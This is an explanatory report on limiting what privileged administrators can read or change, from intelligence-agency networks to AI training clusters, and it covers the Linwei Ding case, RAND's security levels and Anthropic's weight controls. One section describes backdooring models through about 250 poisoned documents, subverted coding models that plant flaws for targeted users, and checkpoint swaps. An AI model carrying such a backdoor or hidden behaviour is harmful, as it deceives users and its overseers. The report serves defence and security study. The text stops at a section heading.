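The factor of 20 depends on the compartments keeping analysts out of most of the material. It would have been much smaller on the network Manning used, where every user could read large parts of the material. If every analyst can read half of an agency's secrets, an administrator with access to all of them can expose only twice as much as an analyst. Tightening the access lists for analysts reduces the total risk, but administrators then account for a larger share of what remains.

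## Running a system without being able to read what is on it

An administrator can expose far more than an analyst because the rights needed to run a machine usually also allow reading its files. Several designs try to separate these rights. The simpler ones limit which machines an administrator can reach, and for how long. More ambitious ones encrypt the files, and even the machine's working memory, with keys the administrator never has. Each design gives new power to somebody else, such as the people who manage the keys or review the software.

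### Narrower rights that expire

Tiered administration divides machines into tiers according to the damage their administrators could do. One tier might cover desktop computers, another the servers, and a third the central directory of users. Each administrator's account works only in its own tier, so a technician who repairs desktop computers cannot sign in to the directory and add himself to a compartment. According to the DoD Inspector General, the NSA completed a model of this kind in December 2014 and sorted its administrators into three tiers. Its policy defining each level of access dates from January 2016.

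Administrative tiers would have helped the CIA, where Joshua Schulte had rights over a website, the virtual machine that ran it and the physical host underneath. But tiers do not hide data from the administrators within them. A server administrator can still read every file on the servers, and the few people who run the directory can give anyone access to any system.

Just-in-time access is privileged access granted for one task and withdrawn automatically after a set time. Google describes its version in *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024. Engineers eligible for a privileged role do not normally have its powers. An engineer who needs them files a request with a reason, a colleague approves it, and the system adds the engineer to the role, typically for less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress.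 The security team audits every grant for the most basic services, partly to find out which tool would have made the request unnecessary.

An administrator granted special rights only for 20 eight-hour jobs a year would have them for 160 of the year's 8,760 hours, or less than 2% of the time. This makes a stolen password much less useful. It helps less against a disloyal administrator, who can choose when to request them, unless each grant covers only one compartment. The system must also close open sessions when a grant expires. On April 20 Schulte reverted the Confluence machine through a session he had opened on April 15, so a one-day limit that only blocked new logins would not have stopped him.

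### Encrypted files and separate keys

Encryption can stop an administrator who has full control of a server from reading the files on it. In a common arrangement, the agency encrypts each compartment's files with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a master key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the keys it stores but does not release them in readable form.

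When an analyst opens a file, the analyst's computer sends the encrypted file key to a key service. The service checks the analyst's identity and compartment membership. The module then decrypts the key, and the service returns it to the computer over a protected connection. The file server handles only encrypted data.

The server's administrator can still copy, move, back up and delete files, or turn the server off. But the copies, including backups and virtual machine images, are unreadable without the keys. The backup Schulte took would have been unreadable if the machine he controlled had been able to write encrypted backups but not decrypt them.

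This works only if different people run the servers and the key service. The key service also needs a list of compartment members that server administrators cannot edit. If it relies on the ordinary directory, whoever runs the directory can add an account to a compartment and request the key in the normal way. The key administrators should have no access to the encrypted files, but they can still destroy data, because deleting a master key makes every file and backup that depends on it permanently unreadable.

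Servers also often need to decrypt files to be useful. A search engine, for example, must decrypt reports to index their text, and an administrator can then copy that text from the server's memory. Decrypting only on analysts' workstations avoids this, but it makes central search, which agencies badly wanted after 2001, much harder. The technician who maintains a workstation can also still read whatever its user opens.

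### Any three of five custodians

A hardware security module can fail, so the agency needs a spare copy of the master key. Anyone who had the whole copy could decrypt everything. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several custodians so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and the agency wants any three of five custodians to be able to recover it. The module picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and calculates 7 + 3x + 2x² for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It gives each custodian one result, in order: 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The formula describes a parabola, and three points are enough to determine one. The first three custodians can therefore calculate its value at x = 0, which is the key: 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers.

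Two custodians cannot recover the key from their shares, because a parabola can pass through their two points and any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so two shares leave every possible key equally likely.

If each custodian is unreachable on one day in ten, independently of the others, fewer than three are available on about 0.9% of days. Requiring all five would leave the agency unable to recover the key on 41% of days. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least three are is about one in 100 million. The custodians have to enter their shares directly into a replacement module, because if they combine them on an ordinary computer, that computer's administrator can copy the key.

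### Logs that administrators cannot alter

Sending audit logs to a machine that a separate team runs stops an administrator from erasing them, but that team could still change them. A chained log makes such changes detectable. The software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one, so changing an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. Someone outside the logging team has to keep a recent fingerprint, because otherwise the team could alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain.

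Google records login attempts to its production machines both on the machine itself and on a separate central system, so deleting one record leaves the other. An administrator who controls a machine may still be able to stop it from sending records, but this leaves a gap that a watchful colleague can investigate. Google also calls detection "inherently reactive" and vulnerable to evasion. If DevLAN had kept separate logs like these, Schulte's deletions would have helped him much less, but he could still have copied the backup before anyone read them.

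The people who run the logs gain the kind of knowledge that Nathan Laatsch offered to a foreign government.

### Reviewed code instead of logins

Google tries to remove most of the reasons for an administrator to log in. An engineer who wants to change a setting on a thousand servers writes the change as code, and a colleague reviews it. A build system turns the approved code into a program and records where it came from. Borg, the software that assigns programs to Google's machines, checks that record before running the program.

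For jobs that the automation does not cover, engineers use intermediary programs, which Google calls safe proxies, that carry out only a defined set of commands. A command that shows how much memory a service is using can run immediately, while one that deletes data needs a second person's approval. Most Google staff can no longer open a command line on a production machine, but a few teams that work on basic infrastructure can do so with a colleague's approval.

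Google allows one person to act alone only if the company has locked itself out of its own systems. It keeps the keys for this emergency access offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. Every organization probably needs such an exception, and whoever guards those keys has the kind of access that the rest of the design removes.

The administrators who remain can change the automation, so code reviewers and the people who run the build system become much more important. A malicious change can reach every machine at once, but a reviewer can examine it before it takes effect, and the code remains on record afterward. This is rarely true of commands an administrator types while working alone.

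Code review might not have stopped Edward Snowden's Heartbeat system. If his boss had approved it, as Snowden says, a reviewer would have seen code that worked as intended. Somebody would have needed to ask whether one site should hold everything Heartbeat collected.

Automation also has drawbacks. Google says its checks can slow the early development of new systems, so some programs always run without them. It acknowledges elsewhere that reducing the risk from human administrators can take engineering time and lower productivity. The NSA's many specialized systems would be harder to automate than thousands of similar servers.

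### Encrypting memory while a program runs

Confidential computing addresses the problem of servers that have to decrypt files to search them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, defines it as specialized hardware and firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that protect code and data from outside access during processing.

In the usual design, the processor creates an encryption key for a virtual machine and never reveals it to the host's administrator. The processor decrypts the virtual machine's data only while working on it and encrypts whatever it writes to memory. An administrator who copies that memory from the host gets encrypted data.

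The owner of the data also needs to know that the right software is running inside, since an administrator could otherwise start a modified version that leaks the data. As the software loads, the processor takes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The key service checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software, and releases the keys to the files only if both checks pass. This lets a search engine work on decrypted reports without the host's administrator seeing them.

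The administrator can still stop the virtual machine, deny it computing power or delete its disk. They may also be able to replace the disk with an older copy, because that copy is still validly encrypted. This could restore old passwords, as it did in Schulte's case. A key service can refuse to release keys to outdated software, but detecting outdated data requires another check. Whoever maintains the list of approved software also gains power over the system, as does the manufacturer of the processor and its firmware.

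AWS has tried to make sure that its own staff cannot see customers' data. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, has no way for anyone to log in to the host machines or read the memory of customers' virtual machines, as AWS explains in *No AWS operator access*. Maintenance staff have a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. They therefore cannot investigate a rare fault on the machine where it occurs, and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design in 2023 and affirmed all the security claims, according to slides from AWS (2026).

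When an agency rents such machines, its own administrators can ordinarily still sign in to the virtual machines. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how to build machine images that lock out these administrators as well, and whose contents can be verified by attestation. The agency has to choose to use such images and give up the convenience of logging in.

Apple went further with the servers that answer AI requests from its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explained in 2024 that these servers have no remote command line, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Staff receive only a fixed set of measurements. Apple publishes a fingerprint of all the software in a log that it cannot secretly edit, and a customer's device sends data only to servers that attest to running software in that log. Apple still writes and signs the software, so it could in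 principle approve a malicious version, but it would have to list that version in the log, where outsiders could examine it.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment, called Apple's design far better than many existing ones. But Apple's servers have an easier task than an intelligence archive. They delete each request after answering it, and restarting a server makes any data left on its disk unreadable, whereas an agency has to keep its reports for decades and let thousands of people search them.

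### Weak points in the hardware

Researchers regularly find ways around processor protections. In a side-channel attack, a program infers protected data from effects such as timing, without reading it directly. A host's administrator is well placed to try this because they can restart the machine and choose what runs beside the target. Google reduces the risk by sorting its programs into four classes of sensitivity and trying to run each class on separate machines. Its most basic services never share a machine with anything else.

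Someone who can physically handle a server may have more ways to get at its data. Apple assumes that a highly skilled attacker with such access might extract data while a server is processing it. It inspects components before installation, fits a tamper switch, and spreads requests across servers so that one compromised server can read only a small part of them. An agency cannot spread the risk this way if one server needs the keys to a whole archive. The unlocked racks that auditors found at three NSA sites would therefore be a security risk even if the NSA had encrypted everything inside them.

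A flaw in the manufacturer's firmware could affect every machine that depends on it. When Apple extended its system to Google's data centers in 2026, using Intel processors and Nvidia chips, it did not rely on confidential computing alone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components capable of leaking user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. This makes a single dishonest or careless supplier less dangerous, but it also makes the system more complicated.

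### The 40 compartments again

The hypothetical agency had 40 compartments, 200 analysts with access to two each, and five administrators who could read everything. Suppose the hardware works as intended, and the agency now encrypts each compartment separately and decrypts files only on analysts' workstations or in attested virtual machines. Any three of five custodians can change who receives the keys, and 20 programmers write and review the automation.

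| Who turns disloyal | Compartments exposed before | Compartments exposed after |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 2 | 2 |
| One server administrator | 40 | None, but can still delete or shut down all 40 |
| One or two key custodians | No such role | None |
| Three key custodians who also obtain the encrypted files | No such role | 40 |
| One programmer whose reviewer misses a malicious change | No such role | Up to 40 |

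The number of people who can read a given compartment on their own falls from 15 to the ten analysts who need it. But the programmers could easily cancel out the benefit. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being disloyal, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the 20 is. If reviewers miss a quarter of malicious changes, the chance of losing every compartment is about 0.5%, the same as with the original five administrators. If they miss only 5%, it falls to 0.1%. Giving each program the keys to only a few compartments would also reduce how much one bad change could expose.

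Encryption does not reduce the chance that a disloyal server administrator destroys everything, so the agency needs backups that server administrators cannot delete.

### Zero trust on American defense and intelligence networks

American agencies are pursuing parts of this under the name zero trust. The DoD Inspector General defines it as a security model in which a network never automatically trusts a user or device, even one already inside. The system checks each request for access. These checks would make it harder to move from one machine to another, but a server's administrator who passes them can still read its files unless the agency keeps the encryption keys elsewhere. So meeting a zero-trust target is weak evidence that an agency has stopped its administrators from reading what is on its systems.

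The Pentagon published its first zero-trust strategy in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025), the strategy set 91 minimum outcomes for unclassified and Secret networks, due by the end of September 2027, and 61 advanced outcomes, due by fiscal 2032. So the 2027 deadline covers SIPRNet but not the Top Secret networks where Snowden worked.

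The Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Activities* begins with an inventory of users that identifies the privileged ones. Organizations may manage identities by hand at first if necessary. The inventory may be harder than it sounds, given the NSA's trouble counting its privileged users.

By February 2025, the Pentagon's 58 components had completed only 14% of the minimum zero-trust activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). That September, Randy Resnick, who led the effort, told Defense One (2025) that the components would "need every bit" of the roughly 24 months left.

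Much of the work depends on reliably knowing who is requesting access. MeriTalk describes a Pentagon memo that required classified and unclassified systems to use an approved identity provider by the end of fiscal 2026 and to create accounts automatically by fiscal 2027. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency was still looking for a company to prototype a department-wide identity system in November 2026, fewer than 11 months before the deadline. The agency called such a system the "critical first layer" of zero trust.

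That agency's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, also warned that staff would need training to run the new systems. He wants to automate configuration changes but said the department could not do so safely until it simplified its networks (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). Replacing administrators' logins with reviewed code would face the same obstacle, because a reviewer cannot judge a change without knowing what else it will affect.

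Civilian agencies have had similar trouble. *Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, found that only five of 22 agencies had addressed all the selected federal guidance in their zero-trust plans.

ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026) announced the intelligence agencies' own new strategy, which protects information itself, wherever it is stored, but gave no completion date. An NSA official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Intel CIOs Tout Zero Trust Efforts for Cyber Defenses* said the agency's earlier security campaigns were essentially what people now call zero trust. The official said years of investment had brought the NSA only to "what we think is good enough."

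In August 2026, Doug Cossa, by then chief information officer for all the intelligence agencies, described a newer difficulty in Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Agencies had been trying to give each user as little access as possible, he said, but AI agents need broad access to work independently. The agencies had no common system for identifying such agents and planned to start testing identity tools that fall. An AI agent that maintains servers would need the same limits as a human administrator, including having no keys to the files it moves.

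## What infrastructure engineers can reach on an AI training cluster

Infrastructure engineers build and run the servers, storage, networks and job schedulers used to train AI models. At an AI company, they are in much the same position as an intelligence agency's administrators, because they maintain shared machines for research teams whose results they mostly don't need to see. Unless the company has divided their access rights, some can copy a finished model and some can change a model during training. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted in January 2026, worked on this kind of infrastructure, but he took documents about how the clusters work, not a model.

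### From chips to checkpoints

A training cluster consists of thousands of specialized chips, called accelerators, that work together as one computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding describes Google's clusters, in which each machine holds several accelerators, several machines fill a rack, and a fast network joins the racks. Google designs some of the accelerators (tensor processing units, or TPUs) and buys others (graphics processing units, or GPUs). A program called the Cluster Management System, which prosecutors called the "brain" of the data centers, decides which job runs on which chips. Most companies would call it a job scheduler.

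A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights. A large model does not fit on one accelerator chip, so each chip holds a slice. During training, the chips process a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicted it, exchange results over the network and adjust their slices. With thousands of chips running for weeks, some will fail, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, to storage that all the machines share. After a failure, it restarts from the latest checkpoint.

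Other systems support the run. A secrets store holds the passwords and cryptographic keys that programs use to reach data and services. A code deployment system delivers the researchers' programs to the machines. Monitoring software records errors, temperatures, speed and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. Researchers watch the loss to see whether a new idea works.

### Who holds the rights

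Companies divide this work differently, but the table shows a typical arrangement.

| Part | Who usually has privileged access | What they can see | What they can do to a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator machines | Cluster engineers | Weights and data in memory | Stop, slow or corrupt it |
| Job scheduler | Cluster engineers | Every team's job settings | Cancel it, or restart it with different settings |
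| Shared storage | Storage engineers | All checkpoints, training data and saved results | Delete or replace checkpoints and data |
| Secrets store | Security engineers | Passwords and keys to the other systems | Whatever those keys allow |
| Code deployment | Platform engineers | Source code | Change the program that every machine runs |
| Monitoring | Reliability engineers | The loss, size and timing of each experiment | Hide a fault from the researchers |

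Shared storage is the part of the cluster most like the backup folder that Joshua Schulte reached at the CIA, because it collects complete copies of everything in one place. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold only 4% of a two-terabyte model, but shared storage holds the whole model.

Some of the other roles carry less obvious risks. Whoever runs the scheduler can often start a job under a researcher's account, and that job can then read any data the researcher is approved to read. The secrets store may contain the key to the storage that holds the weights. Even monitoring access is a risk, because a rival company could use the training loss from a hundred experiments to learn which ideas worked and which to skip.

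Many of these engineers don't work for the company training the model. Google leases part of its supercomputing data centers to companies that train their own models there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. These companies depend on Google's engineers as well as their own, because Google controls the physical machines and the network. Some cloud companies, including AWS, have designed their machines to keep their own staff out of customers' data, but a customer has to check that this protection covers the storage and accelerators it rents.

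Data centers also need technicians, often contractors, to replace failed parts, and they can do this without an account on any machine. A technician who removes an accelerator gets almost no data, because its memory is erased when it loses power. A disk keeps its data without power, but large storage systems spread each file across many disks, and an encrypted disk is useless without the key.

### Two terabytes in one set of files

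A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about four times what the Swiss administrator took home in 2012. At the pages-per-terabyte rate the CIA used to estimate Schulte's theft, that would equal about 129 million pages of text. The model would fit on a portable disk, but sending it over a network would take time.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy two terabytes |
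|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

Companies often store each weight in one byte or less to run models more cheaply, which would at least halve these times. A company that sets a limit should base it on the smallest version worth stealing.

The slow speeds protect weights much better than they protect documents. Each document in an archive has its own value, and Nathan Laatsch thought nine were enough to interest a foreign government. Weights work only together, so someone with half of a model's layers cannot run it and would need a great deal of further training to replace the missing half.

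Suppose a cluster can send out only 10 megabits per second and somebody reviews the traffic once a week. A thief could copy 756 gigabytes between reviews. Losing that much from an intelligence archive would be a larger disaster than the Swiss theft, but it is only 38% of the model's weights, which is of little use.

Stealing weights also differs from stealing an archive, because an adversary can use a model without reading it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, says that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". The adversary does need suitable hardware, which for this model means at least 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But the person who copies the files does not need to understand them, so colleagues would never catch that person reading material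 outside the job, as Jack Teixeira's colleagues caught him.

Limits on outgoing data are also easier to justify on a training cluster than on an office network, because little of what a cluster produces has to leave it quickly. The exception is the finished model, which the company has to copy at full speed to the servers that answer users. Like Snowden, the engineers who manage those copies have a good excuse for moving everything.

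Outbound traffic is harder to restrict on the servers that answer users. If a million people each receive 50 tokens (about 200 bytes) of text per second, the servers send out 1.6 gigabits per second. Someone who could use that much capacity to copy out the weights would finish in under three hours. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

### Ideas that fit in a notebook

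A written description of the methods used to build a model takes up far less space than the model's weights. A 2,000-character page of notes is two kilobytes, a billionth of the size of the weights, and would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in less than two thousandths of a second. Laatsch could have taken such a page out of the building without using a network.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a company cannot secure them all in one place. Experts at a RAND workshop said someone could have given away the attention mechanism,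 the core of most current language models, in a casual conversation at a party.

A criminal group would probably prefer to steal a model's weights, which provide one model that works now but will fall behind as newer ones appear. A rival AI company would probably prefer a better training method, which would improve every model it trains afterward if it has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

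RAND's main recommendation is to divide research into compartments, but infrastructure engineers work across them, as system administrators did at the intelligence agencies. An engineer who investigates why a run crashed has to read its settings and logs, which can reveal the model's design. The same engineer may help ten teams in a month, each of which knows only its own project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company has to share many techniques with operations staff before it can use them. They also warn that an internal AI coding assistant with access to all the code might show a researcher something from another team's compartment.

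The 20 experts in the study gave the highest priority to human routes such as recruitment and careless talk. Their ratings are informed opinion about what is feasible rather than a count of thefts. Still, controls on machines seem unlikely to stop an engineer from remembering a good idea.

### Changing a model instead of copying it

An engineer who cannot get two terabytes out of a cluster may still be able to alter what is inside. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model might write sound programs for most users but leave subtle security flaws when it detects that it is working for a government contractor.

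Subversion can take very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. Those documents would total about one megabyte, and a limit on outgoing data would not block them because they are incoming. However, the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, compared with a trillion in the example above, so the number might not hold at that scale.

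Outsiders can try to get text into a model's training data by putting it on public websites, but they cannot control whether the company's filters remove it. Insiders can study the filters. They can also reach the smaller, mostly private datasets that shape a model's behavior after its main training. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet these datasets less carefully.

A storage engineer might not need to touch the data, because anyone who can write to the checkpoints could replace the company's model with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. Comparing the model's fingerprint with an earlier record would reveal the swap if the engineer cannot also edit the record. This check works only for a finished model, because the weights change at every step during training and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare. Cruder damage, such as adding random noise to the weights, shows up as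 a sudden jump in the loss.

Someone could also damage the cluster instead of the model. Banerjee and Aarne leave this out of their analysis but consider it quite plausible. If a deliberate fault wasted 3% of the machines' time, a run that should take 97 days would take 100, and the staff would probably blame failing hardware.

Administrators matter more for tampering than for theft, because tampering with a training run requires permission to change its code, data or checkpoints. The sabotage cases that the Secret Service and CERT studied also required permission to make changes.

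Tampering is also harder to recover from than theft, which leaves the company with a sound model. If the company suspects tampering, it has to work out when the change happened, go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training since then. It may also have to distrust any later model trained on the suspect model's output.

There is little evidence that insiders subvert models this way. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to try it and foreign governments as the most likely, but the real attack they describe came from an outsider, who planted text in public code that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on. They note that no court has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately have. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling would probably help such a defendant, because an engineer with the right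 to edit the training data has not entered an off-limits part of the computer.

### Linwei Ding's access at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He helped develop the software platform for its supercomputing data centers, including programs that let GPUs work efficiently on machine learning. This was the development part of an infrastructure engineer's job, and the charges do not describe him as an administrator of the live systems.

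The U.S. Department of Justice said in the indictment that Ding's duties entitled him to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models running on them. After the verdict, a senior department official said that Ding had "abused his privileged access" (The Washington Times, 2026). He does not seem to have needed privileged access in the technical sense, because he copied documents that his job allowed him to open, much as Chelsea Manning had done.

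The two sides disagreed about how many other people could have opened the documents he copied. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labeled its confidential files incoherently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Both claims about access could be true, because most of what he copied was not among the trade secrets in the case. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, but presented only 105 of them as trade secrets.

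These covered Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The department's list does not mention model weights. At the CIA's rate for converting pages to data, 14,000 pages of plain text would be about 0.2 gigabytes and take three minutes to send over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, so a speed limit that would protect a model for weeks would not have stopped someone from copying these files.

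### How Google found out

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered him the job of chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to build cluster management software. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

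On December 2, 2023, he uploaded more files while in China, and Google detected it. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google does not seem to have checked his earlier uploads at that point. He resigned on December 26.

Three days later Google learned that Ding, as Zhisuan's chief executive, had presented the company to investors in Beijing the month before. Google cut off his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which was 19 months old. Security camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was abroad. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. Snowden's co-workers are said to have done similar favors for him.

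Google was much better prepared than the CIA had been with DevLAN, since it had the records and could reconstruct the copying as soon as it looked. Its software also caught the December upload without a tip. But nobody acted on the records of the main theft until Ding had advertised his company in public. Searching his full history after the first suspicious upload would have exposed him three weeks earlier, before he resigned, though it would not have prevented the copying.

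### The verdict and the sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft, in an indictment that mentioned more than 500 files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation.

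In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused a new trial and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on August 20 he overturned the seven espionage convictions, leaving the seven theft convictions in place. He found that the evidence did not prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

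On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Teixeira received 15 years, but he revealed military secrets, while Ding stole a company's property. An engineer at an AI company weighing the risk of a theft like Ding's now has a fairly mild precedent.

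Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions are an administrative decision and do not restore the espionage convictions.

### Allegations about hardware

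Other recent cases in the industry concern equipment rather than data copied from a cluster. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an employee of the chipmaker Nvidia in a smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server company Super Micro faces charges over exports to China, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. These are allegations, but they are relevant to the value of stolen weights because whoever receives a model needs accelerators to run it.

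## Safeguards AI developers apply to their own infrastructure staff

An AI company cannot keep all its engineers away from a model's weights, because somebody has to run the machines that hold them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed limits on how many people could reach the weights and how much each person could take out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses several similar controls. But its security standard does not cover insiders who can reach the systems that process the weights, a group that includes many infrastructure engineers. Some of its AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own, now work on sensitive clusters too.

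### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies. They then described five security levels, each with the measures a company would probably need to stop a given kind of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about insiders |
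|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Give access only to relevant groups of employees, and log it |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Nothing specific, though the company keeps a log of sensitive actions that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Cap the number of people with access, end persistent access, require two approvals and screen staff |
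| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Limit outgoing data in hardware, and occasionally test employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervise everyone who enters, and isolate all weights that are not in public use |

Security Level 2 (SL2) does not address insider threats, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, even authorized staff cannot read the model weights directly. Some send text to the model and get its answers back. Others run their own code on a server that limits how much data can leave, or work freely in a sealed room with no network connection.

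Under RAND's proposal, up to 100 people could run their own code with limited output, up to 50 could use a sealed room, and up to 20 could copy the model's weights. The largest group would have the most limited access because it is the most likely to include a disloyal person. Nobody's access would be permanent. At least two people would have to approve every change to sensitive code, and a senior executive would be among those approving each full copy of the weights.

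The output limits can be very strict. RAND gives the example of one gigabyte per researcher per month. It also warns that a thief might keep only four bits of each weight, which would shrink the two-terabyte model described earlier to 500 gigabytes. One researcher would need about 42 years to take that out, while the 50 account holders in RAND's example could do it together in ten months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, or 20 gigabytes for this model. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes a year, so a company would need an overall cap as well as individual quotas.

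Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about whether output limits are effective and how much the limits would disrupt legitimate work. RAND argues that better tools reduce the conflict between security and legitimate work, because an engineer who can do the job without reading the weights loses little when access is cut. But much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, so a company would have to replace or adapt it.

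RAND judged in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This level requires protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented information. That standard offers limited reassurance, since Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both took material from networks that held such information.

### Restricting knowledge of research methods

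RAND's later study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, adds five matching levels of protection for research methods. A company first protects its weights, then takes further measures to protect the methods behind them. It can choose a different level for each, for example if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

Level 3 includes formal classification of data, divided networks and an insider threat program, all of which the study considers feasible for an ordinary company. The top two levels include shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on travel and communication, which would change how researchers live and work.

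The levels divide people and systems as well as documents, so that fewer people know everything. Each infrastructure engineer would support a few projects instead of moving among all of them. A company would need more engineers, or have to accept that a failed run sometimes waits until someone approved can look at it.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists ten controls on access to model weights. A second employee must approve requests for access, and privileged cloud accounts require reauthentication every hour. The network limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and other controls block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Software checks central logs for unusual activity.

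Several of the other controls mainly stop outsiders with stolen passwords. Staff need hardware security keys and company-managed devices, and the systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. An engineer at their own desk with their own key passes all of these checks, so the second approval, the limits on outgoing data and the monitoring matter much more for stopping insiders.

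In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, and its policy page still includes those plans (Anthropic, 2026). Engineers would get temporary access after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval, much as Google's engineers do for its production services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that fewer human and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. That is progress, but it implies that some accounts still had such access almost two years after the plan. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

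### The "sophisticated insider"

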